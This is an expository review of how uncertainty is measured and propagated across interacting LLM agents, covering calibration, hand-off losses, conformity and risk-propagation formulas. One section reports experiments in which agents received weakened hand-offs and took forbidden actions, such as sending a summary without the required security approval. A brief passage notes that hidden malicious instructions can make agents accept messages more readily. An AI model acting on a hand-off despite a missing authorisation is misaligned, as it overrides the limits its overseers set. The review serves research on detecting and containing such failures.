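# Quantifying and propagating uncertainty across interacting LLM agents

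## The problem, and how uncertainty is measured for a single agent

A large language model (LLM) works as an agent when software lets it take actions such as searching or running code, read the results, and continue from there. A multi-agent system is several LLM agents that exchange messages to complete one task. One agent might collect facts, another calculate with them, and another write the answer. Any of them can be wrong. Researchers have many ways to estimate how likely one model is to answer one question wrongly, but these methods take the question as given. In a multi-agent system, one agent's output becomes another agent's input. At this hand-off, the receiving agent usually gets text with no indication of how far to trust it.

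Suppose a user asks what share of its revenue a company spends on research, and gives the research budget as 840 million euros. The first agent looks up the revenue but takes the figure for the wrong year, 4.2 billion instead of 3.6 billion. The second agent divides correctly and gets 20%, when the right answer is 23.3%. The third agent writes "20%" into a paragraph and puts its confidence at 97%.

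The third agent made no mistake of its own. If it were run ten times on the same message, it would probably write 20% every time. Its *local uncertainty* is correctly low, because this is an estimate of how likely one agent's output is to be wrong, made without regard to errors in the messages it received. The user needs the *propagated risk*, which is the estimated probability that an output is wrong once errors inherited from earlier agents are counted. Calculating it requires an *execution graph*, a record of one run in which each output is a node and each arrow links an output to an earlier one it used. Here the graph is three nodes in a line. If a fourth agent had checked the revenue and sent its finding to the writer, the graph would have another node and another arrow, and the 97% might be more credible.

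### What Hu and colleagues asked for

Hu, Dong and colleagues described this gap in *Position* (February 2025), which argues for a research agenda and reports no experiments. They wrote that existing methods typically score one exchange and overlook what came before it. They wanted uncertainty handled for both the single agent and the system, and certified bounds, statistical or deterministic, on the probability that agents' knowledge becomes corrupted or drifts away from the facts. They also wanted measures that combine a traceable history of the agents' interactions with verifiable statistical bounds.

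That October, the same nine authors reworked the paper as *Stop Reducing Responsibility in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems to Local Alignment* (Hu, Dong and colleagues, 2025). They repeat the request almost unchanged, adding monitoring while the system runs, a formal model of how it moves between states, and limits on acceptable risk that people set. They also reviewed ten kinds of application, from software development to disease simulation, and found full support for uncertainty in none and partial support in three. They became more guarded about conformal prediction, a way of building sets of answers that contain the right one with a chosen probability. In February they cited it as a technique already in use for collective decisions, but by October they wrote that it was not yet widely used across whole multi-agent systems in safety-critical domains.

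Neither version gives a formula for the requested bound or specifies the assumptions it should rest on, which leaves much room for disagreement about whether later work has provided it.

### Five estimates for one agent

Any method that tracks risk through a network starts from a score for each output, so it misses whatever that score misses. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) sorts 120 papers by what they measure and how, and most of the single-agent methods use one of five kinds of score.

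**Sequence probability** is the probability of an LLM's whole output. An LLM writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the sequence probability. This needs no extra model runs, but it does need access to token probabilities, which closed commercial interfaces often don't provide. Longer outputs also tend to score lower, because every extra token adds another factor below one. Averaging over the tokens reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Sequence probability also applies to a specific wording rather than to the answer it expresses, so the probability of a single answer is split among wordings such as "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris".

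**Token entropy.** Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the next token: $H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$. It is 0 bits when one token has all the probability and 1 bit for a fair coin. Computing it takes a single run and requires the distribution over tokens, but it can fail completely on small models. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) gave a multiple-choice question to Qwen 0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters. The model answered D with an entropy of 0.000 bits, but the right answer was B. Five sampled answers were D, A, B, D and C, which gives an entropy of 1.922 bits over the answers. That was high enough to send the question to a larger model, which answered correctly.

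The varied answers in that example are odd, because if D had a probability near one, five draws from the same distribution would almost always give five Ds. The samples must have come from more random settings, presumably a higher temperature (a parameter that flattens the distribution), so some of the 1.922 bits reflects how the experimenters sampled. The example still shows that token entropy can be near zero even when the answer changes as soon as the sampling changes.

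One way to measure a model's uncertainty is to ask it to state its confidence as a number. This needs only text output, so it suits agents built on closed interfaces, and it adds only about a line to the response. The stated numbers tend to be high and round, they change with the wording of the prompt, and training on human preferences can make the overconfidence worse. The model also generates the number in the same context as its answer, so if that context contains a false premise from another agent, the stated confidence relies on that premise too.

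**Agreement between samples** is the share of runs that give the most common answer when the model is run several times. This method also needs only the model's text, but it requires many more generations. Taking ten samples at each of 50 steps requires 500. A worse problem for agents is that some steps can't be repeated without harm. If a step sends an email, running it ten times sends ten emails. It can also be hard to tell whether two actions agree, since two differently worded database queries may return the same table.

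**Semantic entropy.** This is agreement with the wording problem taken out. A second model checks which sampled answers imply each other, groups those into clusters of one meaning, and the entropy runs over the clusters $C$:

$$SE = -\sum_{C} p(C)\,\log p(C)$$

Ten samples require ten full generations and up to 90 entailment checks, two for each pair. Small samples also bias the result, because five samples can show at most five meanings, however many the model could produce. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) confirms that the usual sample-based formula underestimates the true value. Its proposed correction estimates the total number of meanings, including those not yet sampled, and also improves the detection of wrong answers.

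Corrections of this kind don't help when a model is consistently wrong. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer with a common misconception. With five samples per question, mean entropy was 0.060 for right answers and 0.115 for wrong ones. That gap is small, and the score separated right from wrong only slightly better than chance (0.58, where chance is 0.5). In the same work, classifiers trained on the model's internal activations reached 0.77 to 0.92, but they require access to those activations. *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* (2026) calls this problem the "wrong-consensus trap" and proposes raising the score when the clusters look fragile, which may help when agreement is shaky. But no score computed from the samples alone can distinguish five identical wrong answers from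 five identical right ones, and the third agent in the example above would give identical wrong answers.

### Calibration is one thing, ranking another

*Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. With perfect calibration, 80% of the answers given 80% confidence are right. The usual summary, expected calibration error, sorts forecasts into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by bin size. *AUROC* measures ranking as the probability that a randomly chosen wrong output gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect.

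Two forecasters assign confidence to the same 100 answers, 70 of which are right. Forecaster A gives every answer 70%. It is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5, so its confidence scores are useless for finding the 30 errors. Forecaster B gives each right answer 99% and each wrong one 98%. Its AUROC is 1.0, and a threshold of 98.5% would catch every error, but it is badly calibrated because none of the answers it gives 98% is right.

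Suppose a task needs three such answers, drawn independently. All three are right in 0.7³, or 34.3%, of cases. Multiplying A's confidences gives the same figure, but multiplying B's gives about 96% on average. Squaring all of B's scores would leave its ranking perfect but lower the average product to about 92%, so the result depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. A formula that multiplies scores as if they were probabilities therefore needs calibrated scores. An entropy in bits can't be used in such a formula until someone has fitted a map from bits to error rates on labelled examples.

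### How errors compound

If each step in a ten-step run is right 95% of the time and errors are independent, all ten steps are right in 59.9% of runs (0.95¹⁰). If each step is right 99% of the time, every step is right in about 90% of ten-step runs and 37% of hundred-step runs.

Independence is a strong assumption, though. Without it, a 95% success rate per step implies only that between 50% and 95% of ten-step runs finish without a failure. The share is 95% if all ten steps always fail in the same 5% of runs. It drops to 50% if no two steps ever fail in the same run, because each step then spoils a different 5% of runs. Lin and colleagues give these limits, known as the Fréchet bounds, for two steps, and the same reasoning applies to ten. With twenty steps, the lower bound is zero.

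All of this concerns runs in which *every* step is right, but a run with an error can still end in a right answer. An agent can retry a failed search, a later agent can notice a wrong figure, or the wrong figure may not matter to the question. If one in ten runs with an error still did so, the probability of a right answer in the independent ten-step case would be 63.9% rather than 59.9%. The final answer can also be wrong when every step is right, if "right" means only that a step did its own job properly. In the revenue example, the second agent divided correctly, but the result was still false.

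### Calibrated steps do not make a calibrated run

One might hope that careful calibration of each step would take care of the whole. Lin and colleagues show with a coin that it doesn't. Let two steps each succeed half the time, and let the confidence always be 50%. Both are perfectly calibrated, and their product is 25%. But if both steps succeed on heads, the run succeeds 50% of the time. If one succeeds on heads and the other on tails, it never does. For two steps with success rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and correlation $\rho$ between their outcomes, the exact expression is

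$$P(\text{both right}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

Calibrating each step separately does not determine $\rho$. Multiplication is exact if each factor is the probability that a step succeeds *given that all earlier steps did*, but this is harder to estimate, and runs with no earlier failures become scarcer at every step. Alternatively, we can define a step as correct only if the run can still succeed after it. The product rule then holds by definition, but nobody can observe whether a step is correct during the run.

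Overconfidence at individual steps makes the product of the step confidences too high, while errors that cluster in the same runs make it too low. In the first test of these two effects, Qwen2.5-32B answered chains of four unrelated questions, with 150 chains per condition. Its stated confidence averaged 0.90 to 0.98, but its accuracy was only 0.73 to 0.79. Multiplying the confidences turned step-level calibration errors of 0.16–0.20 into chain-level errors of 0.36–0.53. In the one condition with a detectable correlation between errors, the predicted success rate was 84% and the actual rate was 42%. Overconfidence alone would have made the gap 47 points, and dependence between the errors reduced it by only about 5. However, unrelated questions are about the mildest possible test of dependence.

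ALFWorld, a simulated household where each action changes what the agent sees next, is closer to real work. Its built-in expert planner gives exact step labels by checking after every step whether the agent has moved further from its goal. Over 512 episodes with Qwen3.5-9B, the product of the true step accuracies at step 20 was 0.490, but 0.622 of the runs were free of errors. By step 50, these figures had fallen to 0.139 and 0.274. The paper's theoretical bound on this gap held throughout, but by the end it had grown to 0.757, which rules out almost nothing. This is a concern for anyone seeking the verifiable bounds that Hu and colleagues requested.

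In the same episodes, the agent stated about 86% confidence in its first wrong action. It later regained the lost progress in 60% of the episodes with an error, measured by the length of the expert's remaining plan. Only 10% of them went on to succeed, which the authors attribute to the steps spent undoing the damage. The figures for Llama-3.1-8B were similar, at 63% and 8%.

At each step the agents also forecast whether the whole run would succeed. The table compares that forecast with the running product of step confidences and with a simple model whose only input is the number of steps so far. Each cell lists the calibration error, then the AUROC. HotpotQA is a set of questions that need facts from more than one document.

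| Run | Stated forecast | Product of step confidences | Step count only |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.125 / 0.591 | 0.084 / 0.630 | 0.046 / 0.562 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.209 / 0.533 | 0.193 / 0.732 | 0.021 / 0.755 |
| ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.650 / 0.293 | 0.093 / 0.662 | 0.009 / 0.768 |

The step counter has an unfair advantage in calibration because it was fitted to labelled runs, but this does less to explain why it also ranks ALFWorld runs better than the agents do. Successful runs there finish early, so an episode still going at step 40 is probably failing, and the agents' forecasts did not reflect this. Llama's average forecast rose from roughly 0.6 or less over the first ten steps to above 0.8 over the last ten, which helps explain an AUROC well below chance. Recalibrating its forecast on labelled runs brought the calibration error below 0.001 and the AUROC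 to 0.498, because the recalibrated forecast was close to constant, like forecaster A's.

Averaging across steps hides this drift. On HotpotQA, the forecast was 17 percentage points too low at the first step and 32 points too high at the sixth, and the overall error of 0.125 combines both. Late overconfidence appeared in all four configurations, including Gemini 3.1 Pro on HotpotQA, a stronger model that was more accurate than Qwen but worse calibrated (though only 13 of its checkpoints came late). The long runs all used small open models, so the sizes of these errors may not carry over to the best current agents. Each run also had a single agent reading its own earlier output, which is enough to establish that errors within a run depend on one another, but not how strong that dependence is when the earlier output comes from another agent.

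Uncertainty also travels by routes other than messages between agents. In *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems*, Xia, Zhu and colleagues (2026) follow it inside a single model request, between the technical parts of a system, and out to the people and organisations around it. Their example is an assistant that answers staff questions about purchasing rules. It uses a measure of how well the retrieved clauses cover the question to decide whether to search again, and a verifier's score to decide whether a human reviewer sees the draft. An audit log keeps the confidence level after the answer has gone out. Memory is another route, because an agent can store a guess and later retrieve it as a fact unless the doubt was stored with it. Xia and colleagues point out that if a signal is lost between two components, no later reviewer or auditor can restore it.

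## What is lost when one agent passes its answer to another

Suppose an agent that searches the web has to choose one of three candidate queries. It might give them probabilities of 95%, 3% and 2%, or of 36%, 34% and 30%. The entropy is 0.33 bits in the first case and 1.58 bits in the second, close to the maximum for three options. If the agent sends only its top choice, the search tool receives the same query in both cases.

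These probabilities come from Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*, who draw a general conclusion from them. Call the sender's two states $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, and let $\Phi$ be the step that turns a state into a message. Here the two messages are identical, so any score $g$ that the receiver computes from the message alone must satisfy

$$g(\Phi(\pi_1)) = g(\Phi(\pi_2))$$

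Even a better estimator at the receiving end therefore can't distinguish the near-tie from the firm choice. It may still flag the message for another reason, such as a figure that conflicts with other evidence, but that is a new estimate, not based on the sender's uncertainty.

### Measuring both ends of a hand-off

*Lost in Communication*, an ICML 2026 paper, tested this with two agents. A subagent answered, and an orchestrator (an agent that assigns work to others and collects the results) relayed the answer. The researchers applied four standard uncertainty estimators to both agents, using three open-weight models and tasks that involved recalling facts, estimating magnitudes or using tools. The orchestrator's uncertainty correlated only weakly with the subagent's, even when the relayed content was held fixed, so changes to the answer can't explain the weak correlation. The paper calls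 this effect "vanishing uncertainty".

The estimators can all work as designed and still produce this result. Let $M$ be the subagent's answer and $Y$ the orchestrator's. Then

$$H(Y) = I(M;Y) + H(Y \mid M)$$

where $I(M;Y)$ is the part of the variation in $Y$ that comes from variation in $M$, and $H(Y \mid M)$ is what remains once $M$ is known. An estimator that resamples the orchestrator keeps the message the same, so it measures only the last term. For an orchestrator that always repeats what it receives, that term is zero. If the subagent's answers varied as much as the second set of queries above, the estimate would be 1.58 bits at one end of the hand-off and 0 at the other. Each figure is a correct local uncertainty.

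Resampling the subagent as well would recover the missing term, but each sample then requires running the whole chain again and repeating every action in it.

The weak correlation is good evidence that measuring uncertainty at the last agent can't replace measuring it at the source. It doesn't measure how many wrong answers get through, because a subagent can be wrong without having any uncertainty to pass on.

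### How much of "confidence laundering" is experiment

Shi and colleagues (June 2026) argue that the hand-off not only loses doubt but also makes a shaky decision look *more* reliable, because a complete tool call or a neatly filled field looks like something already checked. They call this confidence laundering. In one of their examples, a user asks where the composer of the soundtrack for *The Dark Knight* was born. The search results list two composers, Hans Zimmer and James Newton Howard. The summary passed to the next agent mentions only Zimmer and Germany, so that agent has no reason to suspect that there was a choice to make.

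Most of this is argument. The equation above is true by construction, but whether receivers trust a message more because it is tidy is an empirical question. On that question, the paper reports that an uncertainty signal reduced overconfidence in every model tested. Its main experiment is narrower and measures how much of the sender's uncertainty can be recovered from different kinds of message.

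In that experiment, Qwen-1.5B answered each HotpotQA question 20 times using a web-search tool. The semantic entropy of the 20 answers was used to label the question as high or low uncertainty, and a predictor then tried to recover that label from the hand-off. Its AUROC for detecting uncertainty, not error, was 0.618 from the answer alone and 0.667 when a numerical score came with it. A written description of the doubt raised it to 0.785. The best result, 0.874, came from the sender's hidden state, the internal numbers from which the model computes its next token.

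The ordering is plausible, but the low result for the numerical score doesn't establish that numbers are poor carriers.

The labels came from thresholds on semantic entropy, so sending that entropy itself would have ranked the questions perfectly. The score that was sent must have been weaker. About 79% of the 600 questions analysed by difficulty counted as highly uncertain. If the predictor faced a similar mix, always guessing "uncertain" would have matched the accuracy of the written description (79.2%) and beaten that of the score (76.7%). The receiver was a classifier, so the experiment didn't test whether an agent would act more sensibly on any of these signals.

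### Requirements that turn into caveats

An agent can express doubt in its wording, but the wording changes as other agents pass the text on. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) had AI systems relay texts along chains. Texts that began with different levels of certainty drifted towards the same moderate confidence. A reader at the end of such a chain can't tell a guess from a well-supported finding, even though both are still in the text.

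*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, August 2026) reports that firm requirements also weaken when one agent hands off to another. In its leading example, a company must not send a summary to a vendor until a security review approves it. A reviewing agent correctly notes that the approval is missing, but the hand-off describes it as a formality to complete later. The next agent acknowledges that the approval is missing and asks to send the summary anyway.

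Sun and colleagues ran 1,296 such episodes with six model configurations, and the reviewer correctly identified the problem in every one. When the hand-off stated the requirement directly, the requirement always survived and the executing agent never took a forbidden action. Hand-offs that left the matter for someone else to settle weakened or lost the requirement in 76.7% of cases, and a forbidden action followed in 60.8%. Repeated summarising weakened or lost the requirement more often (97.2%) but led to fewer forbidden actions (31.9%), so the damage to a message doesn't by itself predict what the receiver will do.

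These rates depend on the set-up. The tasks were synthetic, and the executing agent was told to treat the hand-off as authoritative and that a caveat was no reason to stop. The repair experiment is more convincing because it kept the damaged hand-offs the same. Adding back the stop order, the missing condition, the person responsible and a safe alternative raised recognition of the requirement from 6.2% to 99.2% and reduced forbidden actions from 85.2% to zero. Restoring everything except the stop order reduced forbidden actions to 7.0%.

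A prompt to check authorisation also cut forbidden actions, to 1.6%, but 95.3% of the hand-offs were still defective. Judging the system by its final action would have missed these defects, and a later agent without that prompt would receive the same defective text. Xia and colleagues describe a related risk, that an uncertainty value can be passed on but lose its link to the claim it qualifies.

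### What receivers do with other agents' answers

A lost warning would matter less if receivers checked what they were told. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (Qu, Fu and Hu, 2026) tested four open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on 2,500 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered alone, saw the answers of six simulated peers, and answered again. In the baseline, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one. When all six peers agreed on a wrong answer, the models abandoned 62.9% of their initially right answers, up from 15.6% in the baseline. When all six agreed on the right answer, the models corrected 51.5% of their initially wrong answers, up from 32.7%.

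| Model | Right answers abandoned: split peers → all wrong | Wrong answers corrected: split peers → all right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1% → 95.5% | 55.6% → 98.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 51.7% → 61.3% | 24.4% → 39.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.5% → 18.4% | 3.2% → 5.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.8% → 79.6% | 44.0% → 59.0% |

The title's claim is somewhat stronger than the data support. The split baseline favours the right answer, which has three votes against one for each alternative, so it leaves more room for harm than for help. Qwen followed any unanimous group and was corrected slightly more often than it was misled. The overall gap is 11 points when comparing final rates and 28 when comparing increases. The other three models were still easier to mislead than to correct, but the questions they first got wrong were probably harder, and the peers gave no reasons that might have helped.

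The difference between models may matter more for estimating risk. Under the same pressure, Gemma abandoned 18% of its right answers and Qwen nearly all of them, so no single adoption rate (called an *acceptance weight* in network calculations) will suit every receiver. Peer agreement also made errors more alike. Models changed 56.8% of their initially wrong answers to the wrong answer the group had chosen, so several agents may agree because they share one mistake.

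Asking the models to reason step by step reduced the harm from wrong peers but also made them less likely to accept a correction. Asking them to reflect before finalising their answers had the same drawback. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) found more generally that methods that helped models resist wrong peers made them less receptive to right ones.

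Stronger models may defer less to other agents. In *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), six models that solved at least 70% of the tasks alone conformed in 10.4% of cases, but the link between ability and conformity across all twelve models wasn't statistically significant. Each model conformed most on the tasks that the other models found hardest. This is a problem for multi-agent systems because receivers defer most on tasks where the sender is also likely to be wrong.

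More agents don't guarantee a better answer. *On the Uncertainty of Large Language Model-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhao, Chen and Su, 2026) compared a single agent with four multi-agent arrangements, using five small open models on six benchmarks. The single agent was the most accurate in 13 of the 30 combinations of model and benchmark. If all five systems had been equally likely to come first, it would have done so in about six. Its wins came mainly on mathematics and with the smaller models. Some of the test sets were small, so individual wins may be noise.

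Zhao and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict correctness from 245 features, most of them measures of token entropy. The first of two rounds of interaction largely determined how uncertainty developed. Within a model family, higher entropy in the underlying model went with lower accuracy, but Qwen models had higher entropy than Llama models and were more accurate. Their explanation is that Qwen tended to check answers at length, while Llama tended to reuse other agents' answers unchecked. If so, low entropy in a receiving agent can be a sign that it has accepted an error without checking it.

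### Sending the doubt along with the answer

The simplest remedy is to attach a confidence score. DebUnc did this in 2024 for agents that debate as equals. Apart from the computation needed to produce it, a score adds only a few tokens to the message, but the gain in Shi and colleagues' experiment was small (0.618 to 0.667). The receiver also doesn't learn the reasons for the doubt. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026) tested a fuller report in which subagents sent their state (including uncertainty), a request and supporting evidence. Removing any of the three reduced the success rate, and removing the evidence reduced it most. Uncertainty was only one part of the state report, so its separate contribution is unknown.

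A second remedy is to send the alternatives. In November 2026 the group behind the laundering paper published a method for this, described by Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LProp*. For each candidate answer, the sender passes on its identity, a vector derived from the hidden state, and a weight. The receiver then revises the weights as evidence arrives. In the simplest version,

$$w_i^{\text{new}} \propto w_i^{\text{old}} \exp(\rho_i)$$

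where a trained network sets $\rho_i$ according to how far the evidence favours candidate $i$. Take inherited weights of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, and suppose new evidence gives the second candidate $\rho = 1$ and the others 0. The weights become 0.23, 0.58 and 0.19, and the answer changes. A receiver that had inherited only the first candidate would have had no second one to move to.

LProp had the highest AUROC for detecting wrong answers in all eight settings (two models on four benchmarks), beating the best of four other methods by 0.08 to 0.28. Its largest leads were on Mistral-7B, where some of the other methods scored worse than chance. It also improved answer quality by 0.3 to 12 points of F1, which measures overlap with the reference answer. LProp used 61.2% fewer tokens than AUQ, which stores written explanations and reflects on them, and 71.1% fewer than UProp, which samples alternative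 runs.

Token counts don't include the computation and storage that hidden states require, and closed commercial models don't expose those states. LProp's trained parts also have to be refitted for each model, which makes it hard to use between agents built on different models. But the hidden vectors seem to help, because the full method recovered more errors than versions that sent only probabilities or a 128-token summary.

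The third remedy needs no change to the message. In *Semantic Uncertainty-Guided Orchestration in Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems* (Knowlton, Guha and Miikkulainen, 2026), an orchestrator tests each worker's reply by drawing four more samples from that worker. It then computes semantic entropy and semantic density, which measures how closely the replies cluster in meaning. It accepts the reply if density is at least 0.8 and entropy is at most 1.1. Otherwise, it typically rephrases the request, tries another worker or consults several. This requires about five generations per reply, not counting retries.

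Accuracy rose from 70% to 78% on StrategyQA, from 19% to 41% on TruthfulQA, and from 25% to 61% on JailbreakBench, which scores the refusal of harmful requests. It fell from 68% to 54% on HotpotQA and from 55% to 45% on MuSiQue, a similar set of questions. Knowlton and colleagues conclude that the method helps when replies are vague or contradictory, but not when the workers lack a fact or retrieve the wrong evidence. This explains the lack of a gain on HotpotQA and MuSiQue better than it explains the drops of 14 and 10 points. The extra rounds may sometimes have replaced a right answer with a wrong one, which would be consistent with the conformity experiments.

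## Calculating risk along the network of messages

Even if every output has an uncertainty score, a system still needs a way to combine the scores. The first methods did this for the steps of a single agent. *SAUP* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) takes a root mean square of the step uncertainties and gives more weight to steps where the agent's situation looks bad, for instance because its reasoning has strayed from the question. With Llama 3 8B on StrategyQA, it raised AUROC to 0.787, from 0.599 for semantic entropy, but learning the weights required hand-labelled runs. *UProp* (Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2025) splits the uncertainty of a decision into the entropy that remains once earlier decisions are fixed and the mutual information with those decisions. This generalises the earlier equation, which covered one hand-off, to many steps, and it improved AUROC by 2.3 to 11%. Both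 methods assume a single sequence of steps, so neither can handle an agent that reads three messages at once.

### A rule for several senders

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PropUQ-MAS*, published such a rule in August 2026. It works on the execution graph and treats an output $v$ as wrong if the agent makes a mistake of its own or adopts a wrong message. The first has probability $u_v$, the local uncertainty. For the second, let $r_p$ be the propagated risk of sender $p$, and let the acceptance weight $\alpha_{pv}$ be the probability that the receiver adopts $p$'s output when it is wrong. Sender $p$ then passes on an error with probability $\alpha_{pv}r_p$. The output is right only if none of these things happens, so we multiply the probabilities that each one doesn't:

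$$1-r_v=(1-u_v)\prod_p(1-\alpha_{pv}r_p)$$

$$r_v=1-(1-u_v)\prod_p(1-\alpha_{pv}r_p)$$

An agent that receives no messages has $r_v=u_v$. The calculation takes one pass through the graph, and each output's risk can be calculated as soon as the agent has written it and reported how much it relied on each sender. This also works for back-and-forth conversations, because every new message is a new node.

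Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if errors from different senders are independent of each other and the receiver's own mistakes are independent of the errors it adopts. The rule also assumes that every adopted error causes a failure, although some are harmless.

In the revenue example, suppose the lookup has a risk of 0.25, the division has a local uncertainty of 0.02, and each agent fully accepts what it receives. The writer has a local uncertainty of 0.03, based on its 97% confidence, but its propagated risk is 1 − 0.75 × 0.98 × 0.97, or about 0.287.

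In Liu and colleagues' example, three specialist agents report to a summariser. The question is how many hours each of four painters worked if they all worked on a mansion for 3/8 of a day, every day for three weeks. The correct answer is 189, but the summariser follows the first two agents and answers 47.25.

| Sender | Answer | Risk | Acceptance weight | 1 − weight × risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
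| Math agent | 47.25 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
| Science agent | 47.25 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| Code agent | 189 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.985 |

The summariser's local uncertainty is only 0.10. Its propagated risk is

$$1-0.90\times0.82\times0.73\times0.985=0.469$$

That is a much better warning than 0.10. But the math and science agents both divided by four a figure that was already per painter, so their errors were probably not independent. If the smaller of their two contributions (0.18 and 0.27) occurred only with the larger, the summariser's risk would be 0.353.

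### Counting one error twice

The problem also appears in a simpler case where the true risk is known. Two agents copy a fact from one source, which is wrong with probability 0.20, and a third agent accepts both copies. No agent adds an error of its own, so the third agent is wrong exactly when the source is, and its true risk is 0.20. The rule treats the copies as independent sources of error and gives 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36. With five copies, it gives 0.67.

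The execution graph shows the common source, so a better calculation could account for it. Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026) point out in *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that senders with a shared ancestor are dependent, and that an exact calculation has to cover every combination of right and wrong senders. There are $2^k$ combinations for $k$ senders, or eight for three senders and over a million for twenty. Even an exact calculation on the graph would miss some shared errors, because agents that run on the same model may have the same blind spot, which the graph's arrows don't show.

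Liu and colleagues acknowledge that both assumptions can fail. They give the example of a malicious instruction hidden in a message, which might make the receiver reason worse and accept what it reads more readily.

### How well the rule finds errors

Tests of the rule used systems of four agents built on small open models: Qwen3 with 4, 8 or 14 billion parameters, and Gemma 3 with 12 billion. The agents worked in a line, reported to a summariser, or all exchanged messages with one another. The local uncertainty came from either stated confidence or sequence probability.

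Besides AUROC, Liu and colleagues report the *prediction rejection ratio*. To compute it, one discards outputs from the most to the least uncertain and tracks the accuracy of those that remain. The ratio is the improvement over discarding at random, divided by the improvement over random from discarding all the wrong outputs first. It is 0 for random scores and 1 for perfect ones.

For final answers, the median relative gain was 7.32% in AUROC and 41.36% in the rejection ratio. The second figure is misleadingly large because many of the starting values were close to zero. In one setting, the ratio rose from 0.014 to 0.117, which is a relative gain of more than 700% but still a poor score. The AUROC results are more informative. AUROC rose in 67 of the 72 comparisons for final answers, and three of the five drops came with Qwen3-14B, the largest model.

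The next table gives AUROC values for Qwen3-8B with stated confidence. Each cell lists the values for the local score alone, the rule with every acceptance weight fixed at 1, and the full rule. GSM8K contains school math problems, MBPP-Plus contains programming tasks, and MedQA contains medical exam questions.

| Benchmark | In a line | Reporting to a summariser | All exchanging messages |
|---|---|---|---|
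| GSM8K | 0.505 / 0.672 / 0.680 | 0.516 / 0.569 / 0.577 | 0.486 / 0.519 / 0.563 |
| MBPP-Plus | 0.562 / 0.573 / 0.577 | 0.580 / 0.615 / 0.630 | 0.511 / 0.576 / 0.583 |
| MedQA | 0.600 / 0.785 / 0.791 | 0.604 / 0.719 / 0.722 | 0.718 / 0.848 / 0.854 |

The average gain over the nine cells is 0.099, and setting all weights to 1 already achieves 0.088 of it. So most of the benefit comes from including the other agents' scores rather than from estimating who accepted what. Several scores for one question may simply be less noisy than one. A plain average of the four agents' scores would have tested this, but the paper has no such comparison. In the SAUP experiments, an unweighted average over steps already improved on the last step's score (from 0.664 to 0.695 with Llama 3 8B on HotpotQA).

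The acceptance weights do track how often agents repeat errors. After each output, the agent reported on a scale from 0 to 1 how far it had relied on each sender. Liu and colleagues found that when the sender was wrong, the rate at which the receiver repeated the error rose from 0.050 in the lowest group of scores to 0.973 in the highest. But the agent gives the score after it has answered, so the score can't be used to predict what it will accept. The score also covers both right and wrong messages, while the weight in the formula applies only to wrong ones.

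None of these tests checks whether 0.469 means a 46.9% chance of error. The rule also multiplies stated confidences or sequence probabilities without calibrating them first, so for now its output is best read as a score rather than a probability.

### When a riskier sender is good news

In October 2026 Ganguly and colleagues objected to the form of the rule. With the local uncertainty and acceptance weights fixed, raising a sender's risk can never lower the receiver's risk, so the rule treats every wrong sender as harmless at best.

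Risk can still fall along a chain. In another example from Liu and colleagues, an agent with a risk of 0.787 passes a plan to a final agent with a risk of 0.738. The risk falls because the receiver has a low local uncertainty and an acceptance weight of 0.90, which leaves some chance that it rejected the error. In fact, it had adopted the plan, and the answer was wrong. The objection is that if the sender's 0.787 changed, the rule would either move the receiver's 0.738 in the same direction or leave it unchanged.

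The sender's risk of error and the receiver's should sometimes move in opposite directions. Suppose the receiver is a checker that replaces the sender's answer with a different one. The checker has probably introduced an error if the sender was probably right, but it may well have corrected one if the sender was probably wrong.

Ganguly and colleagues' method, IE-Prop, allows for this by learning two effects for each exchange. One, $\delta^{(0)}_{pv}$, applies if the sender is right, and the other, $\delta^{(1)}_{pv}$, if it is wrong. The sender's estimated risk decides the mixture:

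$$r_v=\sigma\Big(b_v+\sum_p\big[(1-r_p)\,\delta^{(0)}_{pv}+r_p\,\delta^{(1)}_{pv}\big]\Big)$$

Here $b_v$ is a score learned from the receiver's own uncertainty, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns log-odds into a probability. Positive effects raise the risk and negative ones lower it. If the checker has $b_v=0$, $\delta^{(0)}_{pv}=1.5$ and $\delta^{(1)}_{pv}=-1.5$, its risk is 0.77 when the sender's is 0.1 and 0.23 when the sender's is 0.9. For the same sender risks, PropUQ-MAS would give 0.505 and 0.545, with a local uncertainty of 0.5 and an acceptance weight of 0.1.

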